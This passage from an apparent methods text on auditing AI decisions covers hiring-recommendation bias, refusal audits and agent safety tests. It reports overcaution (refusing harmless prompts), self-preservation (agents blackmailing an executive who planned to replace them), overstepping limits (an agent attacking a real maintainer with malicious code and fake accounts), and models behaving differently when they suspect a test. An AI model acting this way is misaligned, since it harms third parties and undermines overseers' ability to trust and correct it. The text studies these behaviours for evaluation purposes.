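When the recommendations were moderately biased, participants favored White candidates at about the same rate as the recommendations did. Even participants who rated the recommendations as poor followed some of them. For high-status jobs, seeing only non-White candidates recommended lowered participants' probability of favoring White candidates by about 45 percentage points. Participants who took a test of unconscious racial associations before choosing made choices that were about 13% less stereotypical, but none of the direct comparisons was statistically significant.

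These figures may overstate how closely recruiters would follow a model. The four main candidates were about equally qualified, so participants could follow the recommendation without choosing a weaker candidate, and most had little or no experience of hiring. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, who made hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI system. The professionals were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as a system programmed to be fair, and their oversight did not prevent discrimination. According to the EU Policy Lab (2025), the fair system reduced gender bias but did not eliminate it. According to the European Commission's account of the study, participants' own biases still affected their choices, and in interviews they put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

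Recruiters may produce fairer lists when they can look beyond the model's recommendations. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya (2026) studied a real recruitment platform and found that recruiters searching by hand produced lists that were fairer by gender than the AI system's. The fairest lists came from recruiters who looked at the recommended candidates first and then searched for more. The recruiters and jobs may have differed between these groups, so the comparison is weaker causal evidence than the two experiments.

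### Why an audit of the model cannot give the effect on the final decision

Let $M(z)$ be the text the model writes about an applicant with name $z$, and $D(z, m)$ the recruiter's decision after seeing name $z$ and text $m$. The full effect of changing the name from 0 to 1 is

$$E[D(1, M(1)) - D(0, M(0))] = E[D(1, M(1)) - D(1, M(0))] + E[D(1, M(0)) - D(0, M(0))].$$

The first term on the right is the effect of the change in the model's text, and the second is the recruiter's own reaction to the name. An audit of the model compares $M(1)$ with $M(0)$ but does not measure $D$. For example, an audit might find that a model recommends 70% of White applicants and 50% of equally qualified Black applicants.

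| How the recruiter uses the recommendations | White applicants interviewed | Black applicants interviewed |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews 80% of recommended applicants and 30% of others | 65% | 55% |
| Ignores them and interviews 60% of all applicants | 60% | 60% |
| As in the first row for White applicants, but interviews 90% of recommended Black applicants and 50% of others | 65% | 70% |

The same biased model leads to a gap against Black applicants, no gap, or a gap in their favor. Conversely, a case study in *Towards Effective Discrimination Testing for Generative AI* (Zollo, Rajaneesh and colleagues, 2024) shows that a model can perform equally well for each group by a standard measure while fewer Black and Hispanic candidates than White ones are selected downstream.

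To estimate both terms, an auditor could generate a summary under each of two names, then show each recruiter a randomly chosen summary with a randomly chosen name. This works only if the summaries don't reveal the name. It also needs many participants, because each recruiter can judge only one version of an applicant. If about half the applicants get interviews, reliably detecting a 5-percentage-point difference between two versions takes about 1,600 independent decisions per version, and more if each recruiter makes several.

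## Audits of safety decisions and the problem of models that recognize tests

A safety decision is a model's choice about whether to do something that could cause harm. A chatbot makes one when it answers or refuses a risky request. An agent, a model that uses tools such as email to carry out a task in many steps, makes one when it takes or avoids a harmful action. The designs used for résumés and posts work fairly well for auditing refusals, because one message gets one reply. Agents are harder to audit because they may take the harmful action very rarely, and their own steps change what they read next. A model may also recognize that it is being tested and behave differently.

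### Who is asking, and why

To audit refusals, we can take a set of requests and change one fact in the context of each, such as the user's age or reason for asking. The outcome is 1 if the model refuses and 0 if it answers. As with other text outcomes, the auditor needs a rule for coding partial refusals and a hand-coded sample to correct a judge model's labels.

Early tests examined how a prompt's wording affects refusals. XSTest, which Röttger and colleagues released in 2023, contains 250 harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones, such as a question about how to "kill" a Python process. Meta's Llama 2, with its original system prompt, fully refused 38% of them. In 2024, Li, Chen and Saphra varied the user's biography instead. GPT-3.5 was more likely to refuse requests for censored or illegal information when the biography described someone younger, female or Asian American.

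Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, also in 2024, placed short user biographies before ordinary factual questions. Claude 3 Opus refused nearly 11% of the questions when the biography described a less educated non-native English speaker, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography. That difference combines the effect of having any biography with the effect of its content. Comparing two biographies of similar length removes the first effect, though information equivalence can still fail, as it does with names.

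In a larger 2025 study, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues crossed 15 personas with 16 models, three tasks and nine prompt wordings, and found weaker effects. Personas mattered less in more capable models, while the choice of model and task mattered a great deal. They concluded that earlier work had probably overestimated the effect of personas.

A user's stated purpose is harder to audit because it can change the right answer. A model can reasonably tell a nurse more about drug doses than it tells a child, but it can't check who is asking. The cleanest test uses requests that are harmless whatever the purpose. Every refusal is then an error, and the stated purpose should make no difference to the model's decision. For other requests, experts have to label each version, as in moderation.

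Refusals can also hide other outcomes. Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*. They confirmed no sabotage, but Claude Opus 4.5 Preview and Claude Sonnet 4.5 often refused the work, and a model cannot sabotage a task it refuses. Suppose a model sabotages 4% of the tasks it accepts, and mentioning a sensitive topic raises its refusal rate from 10% to 50%. Sabotage falls from 3.6% of all tasks to 2%, although the model is no more trustworthy on the tasks it accepts. An audit should therefore report both refusals and sabotage.

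### Threatening an agent with replacement

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (June 2025) tested 16 models from several developers. Each model worked as an agent at a fictional company, with a harmless business goal and access to email and sensitive information. The experiment independently varied whether the company's new direction conflicted with the agent's goal and whether the company planned to replace the agent.

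The models behaved harmlessly when there was neither a goal conflict nor a threat. *Agentic Misalignment* reports that each of the other three combinations led to harmful behavior in some cases. In the best-known scenario, the agent learned from company email that the executive who planned to replace it was having an affair. When there was both a goal conflict and a threat, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed him in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 in 80%. The models could also read about the affair in the control condition, so the opportunity alone did not produce the blackmail.

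This is good evidence that the two features caused the behavior in these scenarios, but much weaker evidence of how often agents would do this at work. The experimenters closed off the harmless ways for the agent to keep its position or reach its goal. They also used only a few elaborate stories, so the results may depend on the details of those stories, as they would with any single vignette. The two effects also can't simply add up, because if a goal conflict alone leads to blackmail in 90% of runs, adding a threat can raise the rate by at most 10 percentage points.

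### Telling an agent that its target is real

A real incident led to a similar experiment. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a cybersecurity exercise in which Claude Mythos 5 had to find hidden data on a simulated network. The model had internet access, and its cyber safeguards were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the scope of the exercise that affected real people and organizations. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. In its notes, the model called the people it targeted "personas".

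Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested whether better information would have stopped the attack. Long-running agents periodically replace the record of their earlier work with a summary to save space. The researchers produced such a summary from the point just before the model submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 clarifications, for example that the agent was on the live internet, that the maintainer was outside the authorized targets, and that real people would suffer the consequences. The model then resumed the task while another model simulated its tools, so nothing reached the internet.

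They did 25 runs of Mythos 5 at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to all 16, choosing the clarifications at random at the levels in between. The attack rate did not fall. With all 16, the model continued the attack in all 25 runs, which is still compatible with a true rate as low as 89%. When they also added a section telling the model not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 runs. So the model was reading the summary, but a direct prohibition changed its behavior far more than facts that implied one.

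The researchers also asked the models direct questions in separate calls, which works as a manipulation check. After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 said more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in conditions where they gave such answers. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, this gap between answers and actions was clear in just three models. A model's answer to a direct question also may not reflect what influenced it during the task.

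The result has three limitations. First, the researchers replaced words such as "personas" with neutral ones in every version, so the experiment can't show how much the original wording contributed. Second, the edited summary still described an attack in progress and listed ways to continue it, so the experiment measures the effect of clarifications on an agent already committed to a plan. The same facts might have had more effect at the start. Third, the researchers counted preparing an attack as continuing it.

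Depending on the model, between 15% and 45% of transcripts contained a refusal in the summary of the model's reasoning. Järviniemi and colleagues think these refusals came from the separate model that writes the summaries. An auditor who coded outcomes from the summaries alone could therefore record refusals that the agent never made.

To see whether the incident was a fluke, the researchers also put eight models through 100 simulated cybersecurity scenarios. They recorded whether each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise and, when it didn't, the main reason stated in its reasoning.

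| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
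| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical barriers |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score for different reasons. GPT-5.5 might do worse in scenarios where an attack is easier.

### When the treatment reveals the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, stated or internal, that it may be in a test. It threatens an experiment when the treatment reveals the test. For example, an email about replacing the agent informs it about its future, but when the same inbox contains evidence of an affair, the email also looks like something a tester would write.

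Let $Y(z, a)$ be the decision with cue $z$, where $a = 1$ if the model treats the situation as a test, and let $A(z)$ be whether the cue leads it to do so. The auditor wants to know the effect of the cue on a model that does not suspect a test:

$$E[Y(1, 0) - Y(0, 0)].$$

Randomly assigning the cue gives a different quantity:

$$E[Y(1, A(1)) - Y(0, A(0))].$$

Suppose a model never acts harmfully when it suspects a test, and a threat raises its rate of harmful actions from 2% to 12% when it doesn't. Suppose also that it suspects a test in 10% of runs without the threat and 90% of runs with it, and that its suspicion is otherwise random. The auditor will observe harm in $0.9 \times 2 = 1.8\%$ of runs without the threat and $0.1 \times 12 = 1.2\%$ of runs with it. The threat appears to make the model slightly safer, although it raises the risk by 10 percentage points in real use.

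A test can also overstate the danger, because a model that thinks its target is simulated may attack it, seeing no harm in doing so. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore measured whether a model thought its surroundings were simulated separately from whether it thought the test was about its alignment (whether it acts as its developers intend). The lat­ter belief could make the test understate the danger.

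Experiments on people have a related problem. Participants who notice what an experimenter expects may respond by trying to be helpful or to look good. In 1962, the psychologist Martin Orne used the term "demand characteristics" for the cues that reveal those expectations. Correspondence experiments avoid this problem because the employer doesn't know about the experiment. In surveys the problem may be small. Mummolo and Peterson (2019) repeated five survey experiments with more than 12,000 respondents and told some of them the hypothesis. This barely changed the results, even when the researchers paid respondents to confirm it. There is little reason to expect the same of models, because developers train and select them partly on how they behave in tests, while a survey respondent has no stake in the answer.

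Late-2026 figures suggest that test awareness is common and rising. In Anthropic's system card (the report a developer publishes with a new model) for Claude Mythos 5.2, 43% of audit transcripts had internal signs of test awareness that a judge model connected to a choice the audited model made. The figures were 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the card gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of this awareness's effect on the model's behavior. Without that estimate, readers can't tell how far to adjust the card's safety results.

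Different measures of test recognition can give very different results for the same model. In the 100 scenarios, Mythos 5's reasoning mentioned a possible alignment test in only 2% of runs. When the researchers asked afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified an alignment test 45% of the time. The question may have prompted the idea, or the model may have already suspected a test without writing it down. In real use, models also sometimes write that they suspect a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues report that OpenAI found such statements in 0.76% of its internal traffic.

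An auditor can deliberately vary the model's suspicion that it is being tested, a method borrowed from experiments on people. Half the runs in each condition would get an extra cue that suggests a test. If the treatment has the same effect with and without the cue, suspicion is less likely to explain the effect. This works only if some runs without the cue raise no suspicion. Adding a line such as "this is not a test" to lower suspicion could raise it instead.

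### Sorting runs by what the model says

Runs in which the model says it is being tested usually look safer than runs in which it doesn't, but comparing the two groups can mislead. In the blackmail scenario, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 6.5% of the runs in which it stated that it was in an evaluation and in 55.1% of those in which it stated that the situation was real.

This does not estimate the effect of recognizing the test, because the model's statement comes after the treatment and can be affected by it, like the stated reasons in Arcuschin and colleagues' search. The statement also depends on how the model's reasoning happens to go in a given run. Suppose a model reasons carefully in half its runs and hastily in the rest. Careful runs never end in harm, while hasty runs end in harm 40% of the time and never mention a test. A cue raises the share of careful runs that mention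 a test from 10% to 60%, but neither the cue nor the recognition affects harm.

| In 1,000 runs of each kind | Without the cue | With the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that mention a test | 50 | 300 |
| Harm in those runs | 0% | 0% |
| Runs that don't mention a test | 950 | 700 |
| Harm in those runs | 21% | 29% |
| Harm in all runs | 20% | 20% |

The last column gives the false impression that mentioning a test prevents harm. An auditor who discards the runs that mention a test, hoping to keep only natural behavior, would also wrongly conclude that the cue raises harm by about 8 points. Only the bottom row, which includes every run, gives the cue's correct effect.

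Whether a model mentions being evaluated can depend on the treatment. *What does Claude do when it knows you're watching?* reports a small experiment that gave Claude Opus 4.7 the same tasks under different framings. The model mentioned being evaluated in 7 of 150 responses under a threatening framing, and in none of the 150 responses under either the control or the neutral framing. It used hedging phrases about as often under all three.

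A model's statement that its target is simulated may also follow from its decision instead of causing it. As its simulated attacks went on, Mythos 5 more often answered that the maintainer was simulated, although the evidence mostly suggested otherwise. One reason it gave was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but many human programmers have such files too. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 such invalid arguments, all supporting the conclusion that let the model continue. They call this a form of motivated reasoning. Anthropic described a separate incident in which Mythos 5 repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation despite clear evidence that it was on the real internet. Dropping runs in which a model calls its target simulated would therefore discard some of the most important failures.

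Comparisons between models have the same weakness. Claude models released after Mythos 5 attacked much less in the 100 scenarios, but they also suspected an alignment test much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't tell how much of the improvement is due to better alignment. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about this. The runs can't settle the disagreement because no one controlled whether the models suspected a test.

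### Suppressing the recognition inside the model

An auditor with access to a model's activations can assign test recognition as a treatment. The auditor finds the direction that separates texts that look like tests from texts that look like real use, then pushes the activations away from "test" while the model works. Karvonen and Marks used a similar method for race. Because the auditor chooses which runs are changed, comparing them with unchanged runs estimates the causal effect of the change.

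Hua, Qin and colleagues checked the method in 2025 on a model whose behavior they knew, because they had trained it to add optional labels to its Python code when it detected a test but not in ordinary use. Pushing the model's activations in a particular direction made it write code as it did in ordinary use, even when the prompt clearly indicated a test. They found this direction in a copy of the model from before the training, which matters because an auditor wouldn't know in advance how a model changes its behavior.

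Results on ordinary models are mixed. Suppressing these representations in Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised its rate of misaligned behavior, which suggests that recognizing tests had made it look safer. Similar changes made another model mention tests less often but had little effect on its misalignment.

A rise in harmful behavior is the more useful result, since it suggests that the original test was too favorable. But it doesn't prove that test awareness was responsible. A direction found by comparing tests with real conversations may also represent caution, suspicion of the user or the sense that a story is fictional, and removing any of these could make a model more reckless. A strong enough push can also damage the model's reasoning. The auditor should compare the change in behavior with the effect of equally large pushes in random directions, and repeat the removal on texts from real use,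 where there is little test awareness to remove.

A null result has at least two explanations. The model may behave the same whether or not it recognizes a test, or the change may have stopped the model from saying that it recognizes the test without removing the recognition. Even a perfect change would show only how the model behaves in the auditor's scenarios when it doesn't suspect a test. It would not make those scenarios resemble real work.

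### When nothing goes wrong in the test

If each run independently has a probability $p$ of ending in harm, the chance of seeing no harm in $n$ runs is $(1 - p)^n$. The upper 95% limit is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After 1,000 runs without a failure, the true failure rate could still be about 0.3%. At that rate, an agent that handles a million tasks would fail about 3,000 times. Lowering the upper bound to 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 runs without a failure.

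The runs are often not independent, which raises the limit. Opus 5.5 made no attempt to deliver malicious code in 300 runs, which gives a limit of 1% if the runs are independent. But the runs were three repetitions of 100 scenarios. If repetitions of a scenario nearly always end the same way, the effective sample is 100 and the limit is 3%. For GPT-5.5, five repetitions give a limit of 0.6% if they are independent and 3% if they aren't.

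Effects on rare outcomes are even harder to measure than the rates of those outcomes. If neither version of a prompt produces a failure in 1,000 runs, the estimated effect is zero, but one version could still fail several times as often as the other. An auditor needs about 23,500 independent runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the failure rate from 0.1% to 0.2%.

One response is to measure an earlier, more common behavior. In the 100 scenarios, the researchers recorded five stages, from looking into an outside target to delivering malicious code. All the models often looked into outside targets, so an auditor could detect an effect on that stage with far fewer runs. But a model that investigates more often may not attack more often, so the auditor would need evidence from models that do both. Another response is to write scenarios that make harm more likely,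 as *Agentic Misalignment* did. This makes effects visible but doesn't show how often the harm occurs in ordinary use.

Runs that end early also count as clean. Opus 4.8 wrote so much reasoning that it ran out of space before the turn limit in 153 of its 200 runs, so its true rate may be higher than 8%.

### Text that the agent helped to write

A résumé screener reads a text that the auditor has fixed, but an agent reads a starting text, acts, reads the result, and acts again, so its own choices determine much of what it reads. The auditor can randomize the starting text and compare how the runs end. This is a valid measure of the starting text's total effect, including its effect on later steps, but it doesn't isolate the effect of anything the agent reads later.

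Suppose an auditor wants to know whether reading a project's rules page makes an agent less likely to attack, and in fact the page has no effect. In half the runs, the agent happens to start carefully, and in those runs it reads the page 80% of the time and attacks 10% of the time. In the other half, it reads the page 20% of the time and attacks 50% of the time. Overall, the agent attacks in 18% of the runs where it reads the page and 42% of the runs where it doesn't. The page seems to reduce attacks only because the agent is more likely to read it when it starts carefully.

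Nakamura and Imai (2026), in *GenAI Powered Dynamic Causal Inference with Unstructured Data*, extend their earlier method to features that appear at different points in a text. They reanalyze Fong and Grimmer's Hong Kong experiment and find that the effect of mentioning the American commitment depends on where the mention appears. Estimating this effect requires that the feature in each sentence be unrelated to how the reader would respond, given the sentences before it. The experiment's design guarantees this because each respondent gets a whole text at random and answers only after reading it.

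An agent's run has no such guarantee. In principle, adjusting for every word the agent had read and written up to that point could be enough, if the model carries nothing else forward. But two long runs almost never share the same history, so adjusting for all of it destroys overlap. Compressing the history can restore overlap but may leave out the sign of carefulness that matters, which is the same trade-off as with logged posts.

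Nakamura and Imai reduce a milder form of the overlap problem by asking a less extreme question. Instead of forcing the feature into a sentence or out of it, they multiply the odds that it appears there by a chosen number $\delta$. If its usual probability at that point, given whether it appeared earlier, is $p$, the new probability is

$$q = \frac{\delta p}{\delta p + 1 - p}.$$

With $p = 0.2$ and $\delta = 2$, the probability rises to one third. If the feature never occurs at some point, $q$ stays at zero, so the analysis doesn't need examples of impossible sequences. An auditor of agents could ask what would happen if warnings were twice as likely at each step. The agent's own choices would still confound the answer unless the auditor controlled when the warnings appeared.

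A simulated environment gives the auditor that control. The auditor can pause a run at step $t$, copy its history $h_t$, add a warning to some copies, and resume each copy many times. The effect at that point is

$$\tau(h_t) = E[Y \mid h_t, \text{warning}] - E[Y \mid h_t, \text{no warning}].$$

Both groups share the same past, so earlier carefulness can't explain the difference. Järviniemi and colleagues did something close to this with their edited summaries, starting from a single history that they chose because it had led to the most serious attack. To estimate how much a warning helps in general, an auditor would have to branch from many runs and pick the branching points by a rule fixed before seeing how the runs ended.
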